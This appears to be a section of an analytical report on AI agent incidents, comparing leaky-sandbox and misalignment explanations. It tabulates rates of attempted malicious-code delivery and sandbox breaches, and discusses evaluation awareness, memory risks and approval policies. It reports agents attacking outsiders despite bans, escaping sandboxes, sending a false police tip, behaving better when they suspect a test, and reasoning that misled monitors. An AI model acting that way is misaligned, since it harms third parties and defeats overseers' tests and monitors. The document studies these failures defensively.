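### Leaky sandboxes or misaligned models

LeCun blames the people who ran the tests. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an interview, published by Fortune on 1 October, in which LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, "totally preventable".

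Some security professionals agree. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as containment failures whose outcomes still depend on long-established cybersecurity principles.

This reading explains a good deal, because the opportunity to go out of bounds clearly matters a lot. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs when it had an open internet connection and a task with no apparent solution.

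But every model in an exercise gets the same leaky sandbox, so the leaks can't explain why some models attack far more often than others. They also can't explain the October cases, in which agents needed the web to do their work. LeCun's remark about agents doing what people asked fits Haiku 4.5, which had to perform tasks on random pages and performed one, but not the three runs in which Mythos 5 attacked despite the explicit ban. LeCun gave the interview, though, three weeks before AISI published those results.

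His remark is also hard to reconcile with his claim that language models are not controllable, since an uncontrollable system would not do exactly what people asked. He can hold both views if "asked" refers only to the goal. The agents would then have pursued the hidden data as instructed but ignored limits that a person would have taken for granted.

That is close to what Anthropic means by recklessness, which it defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were more like operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their own beliefs.

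Two experiments led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased as well as reckless. In the first, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, the researchers showed each tool's output to fresh copies of the model without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been during the incident.

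The misalignment reading explains why the errors all went in one direction and why models differed. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and didn't find one. The misalignment reading also relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which is an incomplete record of how they reach a decision.

"Misaligned" here describes only an agent that works against the person who gave it the task. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that a model had goals of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide evidence. It has published separate case studies of agents that do act against a user's instructions, for instance by altering records or hiding a code change. Better sandboxes would limit the damage in both situations.

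Anthropic accepts part of each explanation. TechSpot quotes the company describing a "failure of operational security" and conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

### Whether newer models break fewer rules

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises that tempted them to attack an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project. Each model ran every exercise two to five times.

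| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
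| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons behind these rates matter as much as the rates themselves. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but it mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would be difficult, so an easier target or a more capable model might change the result. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it filled its context window before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it in this test. The results were worse in Anthropic's own reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had violation rates of 1% or less in AISI's exercises, so a violation rate depends as much on the test as on the model.

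The most recent figures are better again, by a large margin after a few months. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If the scenarios were independent, that rate would still mean about a 96% chance of at least one breach in 100 of them, although ordinary work seldom offers such easy opportunities for a breach.

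Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test. Such suspicion can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may behave well only when it expects to be judged. AISI's 100 simulated exercises have the same weakness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall in attacks comes from better alignment.

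A model may also look more dangerous than it is because it suspects its surroundings are fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might be more careful with a real stranger. But Mythos 5 made similar statements about real people in July, so AISI recommends treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

A clean record also doesn't rule out a low rate of attempted attacks. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, a model that tried 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049.

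Violation rates in ordinary use are much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, records that monitors found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. A long task can involve hundreds of completions, and at that rate the chance of at least one such act in 1,000 completions could still be as high as about 10%. According to the same notes, Mythos Preview also failed a test of destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for Opus 4.5. But improvement on one test doesn't guarantee improvement in other situations. Mythos 5, a later model, was involved in the most serious of the four incidents, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning.

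Violation rates alone can favour an agent that does nothing, just as a model that always abstains never states a falsehood. Some benchmarks therefore score completion and compliance together. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) gave agents tasks on business websites along with rules, such as asking for consent before certain actions, and counted a task as complete only if the agent broke none of the rules. An agent that finishes 90% of its tasks but breaks a rule in a tenth of the tasks it finishes would score 81%. The three agents they tested scored less than two thirds as much on this measure as on plain completion. Those agents are old, but the measure is still useful.

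Such a benchmark should also include tasks that nobody can finish within the rules, where the right response is to stop. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise like that. It has since added one to its tests.

### What lasting memory adds for an agent

An agent without persistent memory can be dangerous because it may repeat an action, such as paying the same invoice twice. Memory lets it track work that lasts for weeks, including what it has promised and what its user has forbidden. Memory also makes agents more competent, as Wu, Ji and colleagues found when they tested them on unfamiliar websites.

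Memory can also keep an agent from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't prevent the first one. Suppose there are ten kinds of serious breach, each with a 0.01% chance per action. An agent that never learns will average one breach per 1,000 actions for as long as it runs, while one that never repeats a kind of breach can commit at most ten in total. Both have about a 63% chance of at least one breach in their first 1,000 actions.

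Errors can last as well. In the original AISI incident, the compacted summary described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the model's mistaken guess became part of its own record. When Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones in their replays, Mythos 5 still attacked, which means the wording can't have been the only cause. But as the runs with all 16 clarifications went on, the model stated more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, without new evidence. This resembles self-conditioning, although the researchers did not test for that. If a system keeps its notes for months, such a guess could affect unrelated tasks, as a false note from a hostile webpage can.

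Storing permissions in an agent's memory is particularly risky. If a user approves a £200 payment to a builder in May, the agent might save a note that the user has approved payments to the builder, and make another payment in June. It is safer to keep permissions in a separate program, each with a date and a maximum amount, which the agent can read but not change. That program can then block the June payment even if the agent's memory is wrong about what the user approved.

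Memory also makes test results harder to use. After six months of working for a company, an agent has different stored notes from those it had when its developers tested it, even if its weights are frozen.

### Three policies on autonomy

The strictest policy would deny agents any independence until they have a world model that predicts the results of each action. LeCun's argument points toward this policy, although he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. The rule would force a system to consider consequences before it acts, which Mythos 5 failed to do. But on the evidence so far, a world model is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An agent with very limited tools can be safe without one, and a good prediction doesn't help if the system ignores it. The robot tests of JEPA planners did not cover email, payments or software. The rule would also need to define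 a world model, since a language model that writes out the likely result of an action might qualify.

A second policy limits what agents may do on their own and requires a person to approve anything else. It treats the model as unreliable and enforces the limits from outside it, as a mask or a proof checker does. By the same principle, AISI now holds that its test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. In a similar spirit, a White House directive told AI firms to secure their systems after the October disclosures, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

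Limits work best when they apply to effects instead of tools. Withholding a payment tool stops an agent from making payments, but a browser lets it do almost anything a website allows. One model used a browser to send the police a false tip, even though its instructions prohibited five kinds of action. Requiring approval for every click would make the agent useless. But if one action in 50 is irreversible, a person would need to approve only 20 in a task of 1,000 actions. Those 20 are hard to recognise, because submitting a form looks much the same whether it goes to a shop or a murder inquiry.

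Automatic checks can approve some actions in place of a person. If each action has a 0.1% chance of a breach and a check stops 99% of breaches, the chance of at least one getting through in 1,000 actions falls from 63% to about 1%. That calculation fails if the agent's mistakes also cause the check to fail. When Anthropic tried its monitors on three of the incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the checks in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A human approver who sees only the agent's own explanation could make the same mistake, so both human and automatic approvers should see the proposed action and the raw evidence.

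The fresh copies of Mythos 5 suggest another check, in which a second model judges each irreversible action without seeing the history that led to it. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 usually recognised the harm only after several clarifications, so it would have been a poor judge of its own attack. Most other models recognised the harm consistently when asked. None of these studies measured how many attacks such a judge would stop.

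The third policy gives agents more independence as their measured reliability improves. It suits reversible work, where mistakes do little harm and provide data for deciding what to allow next. A coding agent that has made thousands of good changes in a copy of a program can reasonably make the next change without approval, provided the developers can restore the old version. The policy also avoids holding back a reliable system just because it could fail in theory, a standard that would rule out human employees too.

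Letting an agent take irreversible actions requires a daunting amount of evidence. To have a 95% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a breach, an agent must fail less than once in about 19,500 actions. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 58,000 independent tests without a failure, in situations like those the agent will meet and with a model that doesn't behave better when it detects signs of a test. A new version of the model would need new evidence, and the developer might well release another before anyone had collected it. Until testing can keep up, the case for requiring human approval is much stronger for a deletion or a payment than for a draft.
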